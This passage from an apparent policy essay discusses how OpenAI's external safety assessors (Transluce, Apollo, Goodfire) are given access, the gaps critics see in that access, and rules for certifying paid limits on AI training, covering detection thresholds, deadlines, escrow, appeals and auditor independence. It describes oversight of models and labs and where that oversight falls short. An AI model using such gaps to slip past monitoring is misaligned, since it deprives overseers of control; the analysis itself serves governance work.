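| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of the models' internal workings | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

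ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessor needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that this is still much less access than an employee has. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

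Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. According to terms that Zvi quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

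Critics focus on the assessors' limited access to conversations within OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That would discourage the whistleblowers an auditor of research limits would need. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

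Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of confidential material. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone independent of management will see the evidence. These terms are somewhat better than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A payer would still need a certifier who can see the unredacted report, since the removed passages might describe a violation.

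None of these arrangements certifies a limit on AI development. The four assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, but not how many chips the company has, how much compute it uses for training or what share of that goes to capabilities research. Zvi adds that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The company could get four favourable reports in the same quarter that it doubled its capabilities research. Under the accord, too, a company can meet every requirement while training as much as it likes.

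The timing doesn't fit quarterly payments either, since a six-week assessment covers less than half a quarter. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and clear procedures for escalating disputes. A reward scheme could build on that design if it added access to compute records. In the current pilots, an assessor can tell the public that the company declined a request, but a reward contract should leave the relevant claim uncertified until the company agrees or offers equally good evidence.

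### Rules to settle before the first payment

No published agreement contains a full set of rules for certifying a paid reduction in AI development, so the following are inferences from the cases above, applied to the running example.

The standard of proof should apply to the checks, because the certifier can't objectively judge the probability that the state complied. The contract might require that the checks have at least a 64% chance of detecting a specified amount of forbidden training and a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%, and that no alarms remain unresolved.

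The certifier also needs a deadline, because the state has to keep its chips off while it waits. At Patel's rental price, 20,000 idle chips cost the state about $28 million a month. If the certifier took two months to decide, the state would give up $57 million of computing in the next quarter before learning whether it would be paid for the last one. Thirty days might be reasonable for an ordinary certificate, with one 30-day extension to investigate an alarm.

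If the certifier misses the deadline, a reserve certifier, chosen at the start, should take over the file and decide within a further fixed period. The missed deadline shouldn't itself settle whether the money is released, because the recipient could exploit automatic release by delivering thousands of documents on the last day, and the payer could exploit automatic refusal by slowing the certifier down.

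The escrow rules cover evidence that is missing because one side obstructed the inspectors, but an accidental gap needs a different default. Suppose the cameras and meters both fail for nine days of a 90-day quarter, and no other record covers the gap. The payer could release 90% of the $85 million and hold the remaining $8.5 million until the state produced other evidence. This split is fair if the payer wants less training overall. But in nine days, 20,000 chips could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at half of peak speed, so evidence from the other 81 days would not assure a payer that wanted to prevent any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That payer should withhold the full $85 million unless the state can account for the whole quarter.

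Either side should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the original decision. Each side could choose one member of a three-person panel, and those two could choose the third, or draw from an agreed list if they can't settle on someone. The panel would need access to the confidential evidence and its own deadline, and the money would stay in escrow until it ruled. The IAEA's rule against arbitrating its most serious findings makes sense when peace may depend on a quick response. Payment can wait a month for an appeal, but a rival government may need to respond sooner, so the appeal should decide only whether the reward is paid.

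Finally, the auditor's income must not depend on the verdict. A fixed fee isn't enough if the audited party chooses next year's auditor, because an auditor who fails a client may lose that client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

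Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still controls any later, deeper access. An auditor may also hope for something larger than a fee, such as being acquired. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. In the running example, the parties should set aside the audit budget on day 0, separately from the $400 million, and let the secretariat assign the auditors. The secretariat should have a second team repeat some of the auditors' work and bar the auditors from taking jobs or investment from either side for a few years afterwards.
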